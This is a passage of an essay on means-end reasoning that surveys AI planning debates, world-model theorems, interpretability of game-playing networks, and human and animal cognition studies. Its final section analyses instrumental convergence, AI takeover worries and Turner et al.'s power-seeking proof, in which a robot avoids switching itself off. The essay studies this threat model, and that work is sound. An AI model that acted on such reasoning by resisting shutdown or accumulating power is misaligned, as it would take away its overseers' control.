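| Yes-or-no sensors | Situations | Gates that most plans need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 20 million |
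| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

A modern chip could handle twenty sensors, but each extra sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit, and a camera has millions of pixels.

Ginsberg gives the example of a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". A universal plan needs an action for each of the more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this problem, but only by giving the robot special sensors, one of which reported how much of "fruitcake" it had built so far. Ginsberg says it is hardly surprising that the plan works with sensors like that.

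Ginsberg also doubts that anyone could prepare the right responses in advance. Schoppers had argued for universal plans by imagining a baby who wanders around moving the blocks. Ginsberg says that if the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he would probably do something new. Depending partly on whose baby it was, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom.

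Chapman answered with a program called Blockhead. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, so it can spell "fruitcake" if another stack already does. He demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible configurations, and reports that it acts correctly in every one. Its decision circuit has only 152 gates.

Like Pengi, the penguin program, Blockhead deals with the world through a few markers that it moves around an image:

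1. It drops a marker on any block, walks the marker down to the table and back up one block, and then jumps it to the right until there are no more stacks. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. It reads that block's letter and puts a second marker on a spare block with the same letter.
3. A third marker climbs to the top of whatever is piled on the spare block. Blockhead puts the top block on the table, and repeats this until the spare block is clear.
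4. It adds the spare block to the new stack, moves the first marker up one block and looks for the next letter. If there is no next block, it has finished.

Blockhead can ignore nearly all the differences between those 10⁵⁶ configurations. When it is digging out an *e*, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top of it, because Blockhead will move them all to the table. Chapman adds that Ginsberg's counting argument applies to any computation. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because the work would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because real scenes are full of regularities, and Chapman expects the link between what an agent perceives and what it should do to be full of them too.

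Ginsberg noticed a version of this problem himself. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so his count seems to be an objection to planning too. He replies that people evidently solve new problems by "figuring out what to do", and that programs might do the same. But he admits that this depends on the world behaving predictably.

The number of possible plans is therefore not enough by itself to favour planning. Nearly all of them are patternless lists of actions that no one would want a robot to follow. The case for planning depends on whether the useful plans have enough structure to fit into a small circuit, which varies with the world and the task.

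It also matters whether the program or its designer finds the structure. Blockhead clears the junk off a block because Chapman realised it would need to. If the table had room for only two stacks, Blockhead would presumably get stuck, whereas a planner could look for a different order of moves. Chapman accepts that Pengi, which has the same basic design, works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't detect some kinds of novelty. He also accepts that many tasks require people to make plans. He objects to calling Pengi "reactive", since the positions of its markers serve as a memory. But Blockhead's markers record only the present scene, and the program never considers a future one.

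Schoppers took a position between the other two. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) compares a universal plan to a cache, a store of ready-made answers that uses memory to save time. Schoppers thought either extreme was a mistake, but he was willing to use much more memory than Ginsberg.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) showed why universal plans might be smaller than Ginsberg's count suggests. Ginsberg assumed that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings is possible. A world of *N* blocks has about *N*^*N* situations, but Schoppers found that his plans grew only in proportion to *N*³. For nine blocks, *N*^*N* is about 387 million and *N*³ is 729. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables. A rule about "the block on top of the one I want" covers every block, much as Pengi's rule about "the bee I am attacking"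 covers every bee.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, thinks that he, Chapman and Schoppers agree on the distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg had never objected to preparing for likely events. An agent that stores the results of earlier planning still uses means-end reasoning, only less often.

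### Huge, slow or unreliable

This left open how large a plan any particular task requires. In 1996, Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* proved that some quite simple-looking tasks have no universal plan that is small, fast and reliable, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

Their tasks are like a panel of switches and lamps, where the goal is to light every lamp. Each switch starts in the middle and locks once it is moved up or down. A lamp lights only if at least one of its three switches is in the right position for that lamp. With 50 switches, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, ways to set them, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every such panel.

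Suppose someone had a universal plan that lit all the lamps whenever this was possible, and that the plan's size and the time it took to choose a move grew no faster than some fixed power of the number of switches. She could find out whether a panel had a solution by following the plan and seeing whether the lamps came on. This wouldn't take many moves, because no switch or lamp ever changes twice. She would then have the fast method that nobody knows. Such a plan would also collapse the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of classes of increasingly hard problems that most complexity theorists believe are distinct. So a universal plan for these panels almost certainly has to be huge, slow or unreliable.

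Jonsson and Bäckström show that an agent can easily be reliable if one of the limits is removed. An agent with unlimited memory can look up each move in an enormous table. An agent with unlimited time can run a planning program, make the first move of the plan, forget the rest and plan again. This second agent must find the *shortest* plan each time, or it may never finish. For example, an office worker who replanned at every step without finding the shortest plan could keep turning back and forth between the scissors and a box cutter in another room.

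The result covers any mechanism, which limits the advantage of planning. A planning program that has to answer quickly will also fail on some panels. But it can use more time when it has it, whereas a table gives the same answer after an hour as after a second. Ginsberg suggested that the ability to do better with more mental effort might be a reasonable definition of cognitive behaviour. An agent also doesn't have to solve every panel to be generally intelligent, since people can't.

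### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) tests Brooks's idea that an agent can use the world as its own model. It starts with an agent that already does well and works out what the agent must know. The world has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In state *s*, action *a* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. A complete list of these probabilities is a world model.

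The agent then receives goals. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

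Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines every *P* to within

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.053 for goals of depth 201. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, because the bound falls to 0.05 at a depth of 2,001. But the agent can still be ignorant of rare events under this bound. When *P* is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.0033, more than three times *P*.

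The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Imagine a drawer that sticks, so that pulling the handle opens it with probability *P*. A robot has to pull the handle 100 times, closing the drawer whenever it opens. It succeeds in either of two ways:

- it presses a green button first, and the drawer then opens at most *r* times; or
- it presses a red button first, and the drawer then opens more than *r* times.

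If *r* is 0, the robot should usually press red, because the drawer will almost certainly open at least once. If *r* is 100, it should press green. If an experimenter asks about every value of *r* in turn, a perfect robot's choice will change from red to green at about 100*P*. If the change comes at about 35, then *P* is about 0.35. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise. The goal has a depth of 201, counting the button, 100 visits to the handle and 100 results. The experimenter only needs to know which button the robot would press, and never has to watch it pull the handle.

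A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything about the value of *P* from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. If the robot pulls the drawer instead of pushing it, we learn only that pulling is more likely to work. The robot would pull whether pulling works 90% of the time and pushing 10%, or pulling works 2% of the time and pushing 1%.

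The main theorem assumes that the agent is reasonably good at every relevant goal, but real agents are better at some goals than others. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents on varying amounts of experience in a random world with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

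In *World Models in Pieces* (2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues go further and prove that an imperfect agent with a fixed choice of action for each state and goal can't keep the same failure rate at all depths. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each step is only about 37% as likely to complete a hundred steps. Lu and colleagues replace the general theorem with one about a single transition, such as logging in to a website. An agent that does well on bets about that step must know roughly how likely it is to work, even if the agent knows little else. If the step works with probability 0.5, the failure rate is 0.1 and there are 50 repetitions, the estimate is within about 0.044 of the true probability. Their check requires already knowing that probability, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge but not uncover new facts about the world.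 *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that an agent that can achieve a particular set of intended results must have a partial world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. The failure rate has to be below one half, because a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. For example, if the robot is indifferent between betting that the drawer will open once and betting that it will stay shut seven times in a row, it must put *P* at about 0.2.

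A robot that can't see a drawer can still need to know how often it opens because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals are about what really happens. The robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals were about what the robot observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

### Knowing the odds without planning

These theorems are strong evidence against the idea that an agent could handle a wide range of long tasks without knowing how its actions affect the world. They are much weaker evidence that it must plan. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Ned Block's gigantic table would pass the test. If it listed the right button for every value of *r*, the experimenter could work out *P* from the list, even though looking up a button involves no prediction.

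The goals in the proof also don't require the agent to find its own subgoals, because each goal already includes the sequence of subgoals. The robot does have to reach the drawer, perhaps through rooms that the goal doesn't mention, but in the original proof it can follow a fixed rule that gives one action for each state. In Cifuentes's version it can wander at random, since it has no deadline and will get there eventually. The robot only has to think about which button to press, and for this it needs *P* and some arithmetic. Cifuentes suspects that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to be quick.

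Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an actual agent couldn't be a table of answers to all of them. It would have to produce its answers from something much more compact, most obviously by predicting what would happen. The fruitcake dispute arises here too, because Blockhead also produces correct actions for an astronomical number of situations from something very compact, without predicting anything.

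In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes a policy and a world model as two kinds of prediction that one system can learn together. Knowledge of the consequences of actions can therefore shape the policy during training without the agent consulting that knowledge when it acts.

Some researchers are looking for a theorem about what happens inside an agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, and leaves open whether a policy without that structure could perform well in many environments. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a small part of such a theorem, showing that very simple machines that meet certain standards of robustness must share a structural feature, but this is far from showing that they plan.

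### Game-playing networks

Researchers can also train a network without a planning program and then examine its internal computations. Chess is a good first case because Ginsberg used it as an example of a problem that no universal plan of reasonable size could handle. Moving one piece one square can change the best move, so he saw no reason to expect a compact rule for choosing moves.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind came fairly close to producing one. They took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers on the resulting examples, about 15 billion in all. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest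 estimate, without working through any sequence of moves and replies. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

This network is very small compared with the number of possible chess positions, so Ginsberg was too pessimistic about how compactly a chess policy could be stored. But it resembles Schoppers's cache in that it learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. It also has a weakness like the forgetful planner's. When it is winning easily, many moves look almost equally good, and it may drift between them without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish take over in some of these positions.

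A network without a search program might still learn to look ahead within its own calculations. Erik Jenner and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, with the program's search turned off. They chose puzzles that a weaker network got wrong, so that simple rules of thumb would be less likely to solve them.

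For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position in which the best first move was no longer good. While the network processed the original position, they replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered position. This often impaired the network's choice of first move most when the square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. The choice of first move therefore depended partly on the network's representation of a later one. They also trained a simple program to predict the second move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time in positions where the network favored a single line of play.

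This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but only by a few moves and in positions chosen because they require it. It doesn't show that the network compares many possible futures, as a full search would. Like the network that learned from Stockfish, Leela's network was also trained partly to imitate the results of searches, which are a form of planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Bush and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible. The agent learned by trial and error from rewards, and its designers gave it neither a world model nor a search program. For each square, the researchers could read from the agent's internal activity the direction from which it would next step onto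 the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a route for the agent and for each box.

Bush and colleagues watched the agent build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, sometimes dropping a route that turned out to be blocked. To test whether the routes affected its behaviour, they altered its internal activity to represent a longer route than it would normally take. In many cases the agent then took the longer route.

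This comes close to the definition of means-end reasoning with *A*, *M* and *G*. The agent represents the present layout, and also a box at squares it hasn't reached yet and where the agent earns no reward. The agent pushes the box through those squares on the way to a target. Changing the representation changes what the agent does, which supports the "because" in the definition. The case is still narrow, since the agent always has the same kind of goal and may not be able to use these routes for anything except pushing boxes.

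The agent also does better when it has time to think. Researchers at DeepMind found that an agent of this kind solved more levels if it could run its calculations for a few extra steps before moving. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later trained a similar agent and found that it often made pointless moves at the start of a level, such as walking in a circle, even though every step carried a small penalty. It made fewer of these moves when given extra time to calculate first, so it had probably learned to use them to gain time for working out what to do. Later in training, the extra time stopped helping on easier levels but still helped on hard ones. By Ginsberg's suggested definition, the agent's behaviour on the hard levels therefore counts as cognitive.

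## What studies of humans and other animals show

The Sokoban agent can work out where to push a box, but it can't do much else. People can work on almost any problem, though some do this better than others. Psychologists can compare them to look for what explains success across many different tasks. One proposal is that people who are good at solving new problems are good at splitting them into parts.

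### Puzzles in pieces

Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean the ability to solve new, complex problems where earlier learning is little help. They often measure it with a two-by-two grid of shapes whose bottom right cell is empty. A person has to work out what changes between the top left cell and the top right one, then apply the same change to the bottom left cell to find the missing shape. Scores on such tests partly predict how well people do at school and at work.

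The puzzles are hard for several reasons. If a cell contains three shapes that change in different ways, the person has to remember her answer for one shape while she works on the next, then find the option that gets all three right. Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, suspected that the main difficulty was picking out one shape at a time, so they made everything else about the puzzles easy. They asked adults to draw the missing cell instead of choosing it from a list, so that nobody had to keep a finished shape in mind. In one experiment they also removed the time limit.

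Adults with low fluid intelligence still did badly, but most of the errors disappeared when Duncan and colleagues gave each shape its own grid, so that the page showed three easy puzzles instead of one hard one. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), scores on the modified test also correlated strongly with those on the Cattell Culture Fair, a standard intelligence test.

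O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10 at four Irish primary schools. Each child did ten puzzles in each layout and had to draw three shapes per puzzle. The children got 56% of the shapes right when they were combined and 89% when they were separate. With the combined layout, more than half of their mistakes were shapes that appeared elsewhere in the grid but didn't belong in the empty cell. The average child made about eight of these mistakes with the combined layout and fewer than two with the separate one.

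Adults with low fluid intelligence gained the most from the new layout, but children with low fluid intelligence gained no more than other children. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that all children of this age, like low-scoring adults, seldom split up a problem unless someone does it for them.

That may be right, but another of their results suggests that fluid intelligence involves more than splitting problems. Fluid intelligence accounted for 16% of the variation in the children's scores on the combined puzzles and 14% on the separate ones. If the tests mostly measured the ability to split problems, fluid intelligence should have mattered much less on the puzzles that were already split. The children still had to understand how one shape related to another, and Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, argues that fluid intelligence could be this ability.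 Splitting also seems to matter separately, since O'Brien, in *Understanding how deficits in sub- and higher- order cognitive processes impact problem-solving*, found that it helped to predict children's reasoning even after she accounted for their working memory and mental speed.

Splitting a puzzle into parts also differs from pursuing one state for the sake of another. Reaching the fountain puts the visitor lost in the enormous building in a position to look for the statue, but drawing the triangle correctly doesn't help a child work out what to do about the square. One could call each shape a means to the finished drawing, but the child doesn't have to draw one shape to make another possible. The experiments therefore connect general ability with one part of planning, and leave open whether it also depends on the rest.

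### Knowing the rule and not following it

Children who did the separate puzzles first were no better at the combined ones, although the instructions had told them to take one shape at a time. People can evidently know a good method without using it. A more extreme case is "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but doesn't act on it. Patients with severe frontal lobe damage often do this, and healthy people do it too when a task is new and complicated.

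Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, studied it in 88 adults with IQs from 76 to 139. Each person learned five rules about which key to press for different pictures of animals, and five more for a similar task with coloured shapes. The experimenters questioned and corrected each person until they answered every question about the rules correctly. Then the pictures appeared for two seconds each.

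Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly less than a quarter of the time when it applied. This happened in 28% of cases, and in 65% of those the person could still give the rule correctly at the end. People's average scores for following rules correlated 0.57 with Culture Fair IQ, so one could account for about a third of the variation in the other. Scores for repeating back a list of digits correlated only 0.38 with IQ. When the researchers left out every rule that people had forgotten by the end, the correlation between rule following and IQ was still 0.57.

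Someone who neglects a rule is much like the office worker who means to listen to her headphones, knows she must fetch the scissors, and stays in her chair. Duncan and colleagues think that people must turn instructions into a kind of mental program that brings up the right rule at the right moment, and that people with high fluid intelligence build these programs better. In earlier work they found that people neglected a rule more often if the instructions had included more rules, even when they knew they could ignore the others.

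But following the rules takes no means-end reasoning. A table with five entries, each linking a kind of picture to a key, would be enough to do the task perfectly. The difficult part seems to be setting up the table from a description given a few minutes earlier. So goal neglect fits at least as well with the view that capable people quickly set up suitable responses as with the view that they plan when they act.

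### Feeding the rat first

Researchers can use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making the food cause sickness, and gives the rat the lever again. The lever usually produces no food during this test, so the rat can't discover by pressing it that it no longer enjoys the food. If the rat presses less anyway, it must be drawing on what it learned about the lever and on how much it wants the food now.

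Rats often press a lever less when they no longer want the food it delivers, but in some experiments, rats that had been trained for very long kept pressing. Psychologists explain this as a shift from goal-directed action to habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the pressing directly. A habit saves the effort of considering the result, but it leads to some useless behaviour when the result is no longer worth having.

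The shift doesn't always happen. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions still pressed it less when they had just had alcohol than when they had just had sugar solution. As training went on, some rats became less sensitive to having just had alcohol, but others became more sensitive.

The evidence in people is weaker still. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys for two snack foods, for either one day or three, and then let them eat one of the foods until they were sick of it. The one-day group then pressed less for that food, while the three-day group kept pressing. This resembled the rat result, but three later studies failed to reproduce it. One of these, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, lists five failed attempts to produce habits by training,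 including one in which people learned to avoid electric shocks.

In two of the failed replications, after just one day of training, most people kept pressing for food they were supposed to no longer want. The researchers concluded that the task formed habits so effectively that extra training made no difference. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it during the test, and they might have wanted to take it home.

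Vázquez-Millán and colleagues trained 107 students for one day or three to press for two rewards, then announced that one of the rewards would now cost them money. The longer training made no difference, and most students in both groups stopped pressing for that reward. Those who carried on were more likely than those who stopped to have misunderstood the change. A sample of this size could have missed a small effect of training, but it seems unlikely that most people form a rigid habit in a day when most of these students stopped once pressing lost them money.

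People do have habits, which show up when people must respond very fast. In experiments with a strict time limit, people make the old response, but the same people make the right one if they have a moment longer. Three days of pressing keys is also far less practice than twenty years of driving.

Even a strong habit may serve a plan. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a goal-directed process chooses a habit as one way to reach a goal, and the habit then runs as a single unit without any check on its separate steps. Korf's program similarly treats a fixed sequence of moves as one move. A commuter who decides to drive to the station to catch a train might then make every turn without thinking. On this account, much of the behaviour that impressed Dreyfus could be truly automatic and still depend on means-end reasoning at a higher level.

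### Papineau runs out of definitions

Combining two facts about apples is harder than pressing a lever that has always produced food, and Papineau's primate failed at it. Papineau hoped to show that the ability to combine such facts separates people from all other animals. He tried several definitions of this ability, but for each one he found an animal that met it.

Pavlov's dogs are a counterexample to his first idea, that an animal can do something for an end in new circumstances only if it or its ancestors have already gained that end by doing so in those circumstances. A hungry dog that has often heard a bell before being fed will go to the feeding place when it hears the bell alone, even if no dog in its family has ever gained anything by responding to a bell.

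Anthony Dickinson's experiments with rats show that an animal can also take an action for a result it has never got from that action before. While the rats were hungry but not thirsty, they learned to press a lever for dry pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. When they were later thirsty, they didn't favour the chain at first. But after a chance to drink the solution while thirsty, away from the apparatus, they went back and pulled the chain, although they had never quenched their thirst that way.

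Dickinson thinks the rats combine two facts: the chain brings the solution, and the solution quenches thirst. Papineau agrees that this is an inference but doesn't think it requires anything like sentences in the head. While hungry, the rats could have come to want the solution for itself and to pull the chain whenever they wanted it. Drinking it when thirsty could then have made thirst trigger the same desire. Papineau's primate could come to shake the tree at the sight of a predator in the same way. The rats would behave the same whether they treat the solution as a means, as Dickinson's account implies, or want it for itself, as Papineau's does.

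Papineau's last suggestion was that only people can learn what leads to what by watching. He had heard about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico whose trainers sometimes put coconuts in the campfire, where they burst open. The monkeys enjoyed the coconuts but never seemed to realise that they could put them in the fire themselves. A person could learn how to do this by seeing a coconut fall into a fire by accident.

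Thomas Zentall and colleagues let Japanese quail watch another quail peck at a treadle or step on it. The watchers copied the action only if they had seen it earn food, so they were not just mimicking. A later experiment found that they also had to be hungry while watching, and that becoming hungry afterwards was not enough. If the quail had simply learned how to get food, they could have used that information later, when they became hungry. Papineau guesses that a hungry watcher feels a faint version of the other bird's satisfaction, which rewards its own urge to copy, but he admits that hungry birds may just pay more attention to food.

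One view is that means-end reasoning developed in steps, each adding something to older ways of controlling behaviour, and that language later let people combine facts without limit. If so, the question of whether an animal can reason about means may not have a yes-or-no answer. Quail pass one test that people once thought only humans could pass, but they don't have general intelligence, so some capacity to connect actions with results is clearly not enough for it.

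### Sticks, stones and coconuts

Tool use looks more like the office worker's errand, because an animal often has to get an object it can't eat before it can reach food. In Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, a chimpanzee moved a box so that it could climb up to some bananas. Rooks have dropped stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach, and orangutans have done the same by spitting water into a tube. New Caledonian crows have used a short stick to get a longer one, and the longer one to get food. The longer stick is a good candidate for *M*, since the crow can't eat it and can't reach it at the start.

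When food was behind an opening too narrow for an adult, some orangutan mothers pushed their young through to fetch it and then stole it from them.

Sceptics have found ways to explain nearly all of this by association. If the short stick lies close to the long one, a crow poking about may knock the long one free by luck. Researchers also often train animals on one stage of a task at a time. A crow that has learned to get food with a long stick may come to value the stick itself, as the primate could come to want apples. The stages then form a chain, and the crow never has to consider the food while reaching for the short stick.

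It can be hard to tell whether an animal's behavior comes from instrumental reasoning. In a troop of about a thousand rhesus monkeys, only one, known as 84J, was seen opening coconuts by carrying them to a concrete dock and throwing them down with a special toss. Someone who saw only the finished behavior couldn't tell whether the monkey had reasoned that it needed a hard surface or had learned the method by dropping many coconuts in many places.

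Devaluation, or making the animal stop wanting the food, can separate the two explanations. A chain links each situation to the next action and leaves out the final result, so an animal with only a chain should keep fetching the long stick after devaluation. An animal that fetches the stick to get the food should stop. Rats pass this test with levers, which makes it implausible that crows and apes have only chains. Rats also learn from more than the results of their own movements. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues reported in 2006 that rats can learn by passive observation whether one event causes another or both have a common cause, and act accordingly.

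The animals that show the best evidence of means-end reasoning, such as apes and crows, are also among the most versatile problem solvers, as one would expect if general ability depended on such reasoning. But this pattern is weak evidence, because researchers give these animals the hardest tests on the grounds that they seem clever. Researchers would learn more from finding an animal that did well at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks but failed every test of acting for a result.

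### Clever people and bad choices

Keith Stanovich has argued for decades that intelligent people often don't make much better choices than others. If he is right, intelligence is probably not mostly skill at choosing means. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which many well-known biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. One was the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an operation sounds better to people told that nine in ten patients survive it than to people told that one in ten dies. Another was the tendency to keep spending on a failing project because one has already spent so much.

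The result depends partly on how researchers run the test. If one group reads about survivors and another reads about deaths, intelligent people are about as likely as others to be swayed by the wording. Someone who read both descriptions would have a strong hint that the wording shouldn't matter. Intelligence does help with other tasks. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West put its correlations with various tests of scientific and probabilistic reasoning at about 0.20 to 0.35, which would account for only 4% to 12% of the variation in scores. Many of these studies used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, which tends to make correlations smaller.

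Other researchers have found a closer connection between rationality and general intelligence. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people several tests of each. They estimated what the tests of each kind had in common, which removes much of the noise in any single test. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.54, which is substantial but leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Some of the rationality tests also had little in common with the rest, so there may be no single ability to choose rationally.

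Timothy Bates went further, concluding from tests of a large sample of twins that rationality is not a separate ability and that tests of it are a good way to measure general intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes this finding as evidence that irrationality may just be lower intelligence. The disagreement with Stanovich probably stems partly from the choice of tests, since his most striking results concern particular biases rather than rationality as a whole.

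Even if Stanovich is right, his results are mainly about norms. He distinguishes instrumental rationality from having beliefs that fit the world, and according to the John Templeton Foundation, his test of rational thinking examines both. A patient who refuses an operation because of how the surgeon described it has made an inconsistent choice, but she can still work out which train will get her to a different hospital. Everyone in these studies is capable of this kind of means-end reasoning, so the differences between them can't show what a person would be like without it.

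Means-end reasoning can make a bad choice worse. An engineer might refuse to close her failing company because she has already put ten years into it. If she is very good at working out how to keep it going, she may raise another million pounds, negotiate a cheaper lease and talk her best employees out of leaving, and end up worse off than if she had been less skilled.

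## Whether means-end reasoning leads to seeking survival and power

An engineer who wants to rescue her company needs money, and so does someone who wants to sail round the world or open a donkey sanctuary. All of them also have to stay alive for a while. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that advanced AI would have needs like these whatever people built it to do. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and his list of convergent subgoals has five items:

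- survival, because an agent that no longer exists can do little for its goals;
- keeping its final goals, because an agent that wants paperclips will probably end up with fewer of them if it stops wanting them;
- better thinking;
- better technology;
- more resources.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different ends will tend to pursue these things. Crawford (2023) sums it up by adapting a line of Carl Sagan's: anyone who wants to make an apple pie must first become dictator of the universe. Many writers now treat all of these pursuits as forms of power-seeking. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that staying alive, gaining resources and learning more all increase what an agent can do.

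Thorstad's point about robbing a bank was that a state can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Thorstad goes on to separate three claims that people often run together:

1. Some states would improve the chances of achieving many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those states.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

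The worry that AI will take over the world depends on the third claim. Most people pursue money to some extent, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people don't find world domination appealing.

An agent may also have ordinary reasons not to pursue something that would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him, but he isn't going to try to become one because he would rather have the time. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build up resources first, since that would delay the milk.

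Some people have told Gallow that getting resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the drawbacks are small without assuming something about its desires. This seems only partly right, because a more capable agent will often need less time and be less likely to fail, whatever it wants, and both make the attempt more worthwhile.

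### Three rooms and an off switch

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). A small example shows how the result works.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can either switch itself off for good or walk into the kitchen. Once in the kitchen, it can stay or move on to the library or the workshop. It cares only about where it ends up, and there are four possible outcomes: off, kitchen, library and workshop. They are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the robot, but we don't know which outcome has which value.

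There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four numbers. Being off gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the robot does best by staying on. If every assignment is equally likely, the probability that staying on is best is therefore 3/4. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would be 99/100. The robot stays on because it has to be on to reach the room it likes best, so it doesn't need to value being on for its own sake.

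Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over all the rewards it might care about. Their formula is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones, and E averages over possible rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

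Suppose the reward for each of the robot's four states is drawn independently from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Being off then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, while being in the kitchen has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

Turner and colleagues prove that one action is best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as another if the two lead to separate parts of the world and the first leaves open a copy of every future that the second does. (One future is a copy of another if they differ only in which states they contain.) Staying in the kitchen forever is a copy of being off forever, and the futures in the library and the workshop are extra.

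They make several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the reward at each moment depends only on the current state.
- The agent adds up its rewards over time, counting later ones less at a fixed rate, and always acts in the best possible way.
- "Most" rewards means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with no arrangement counting for more than another.

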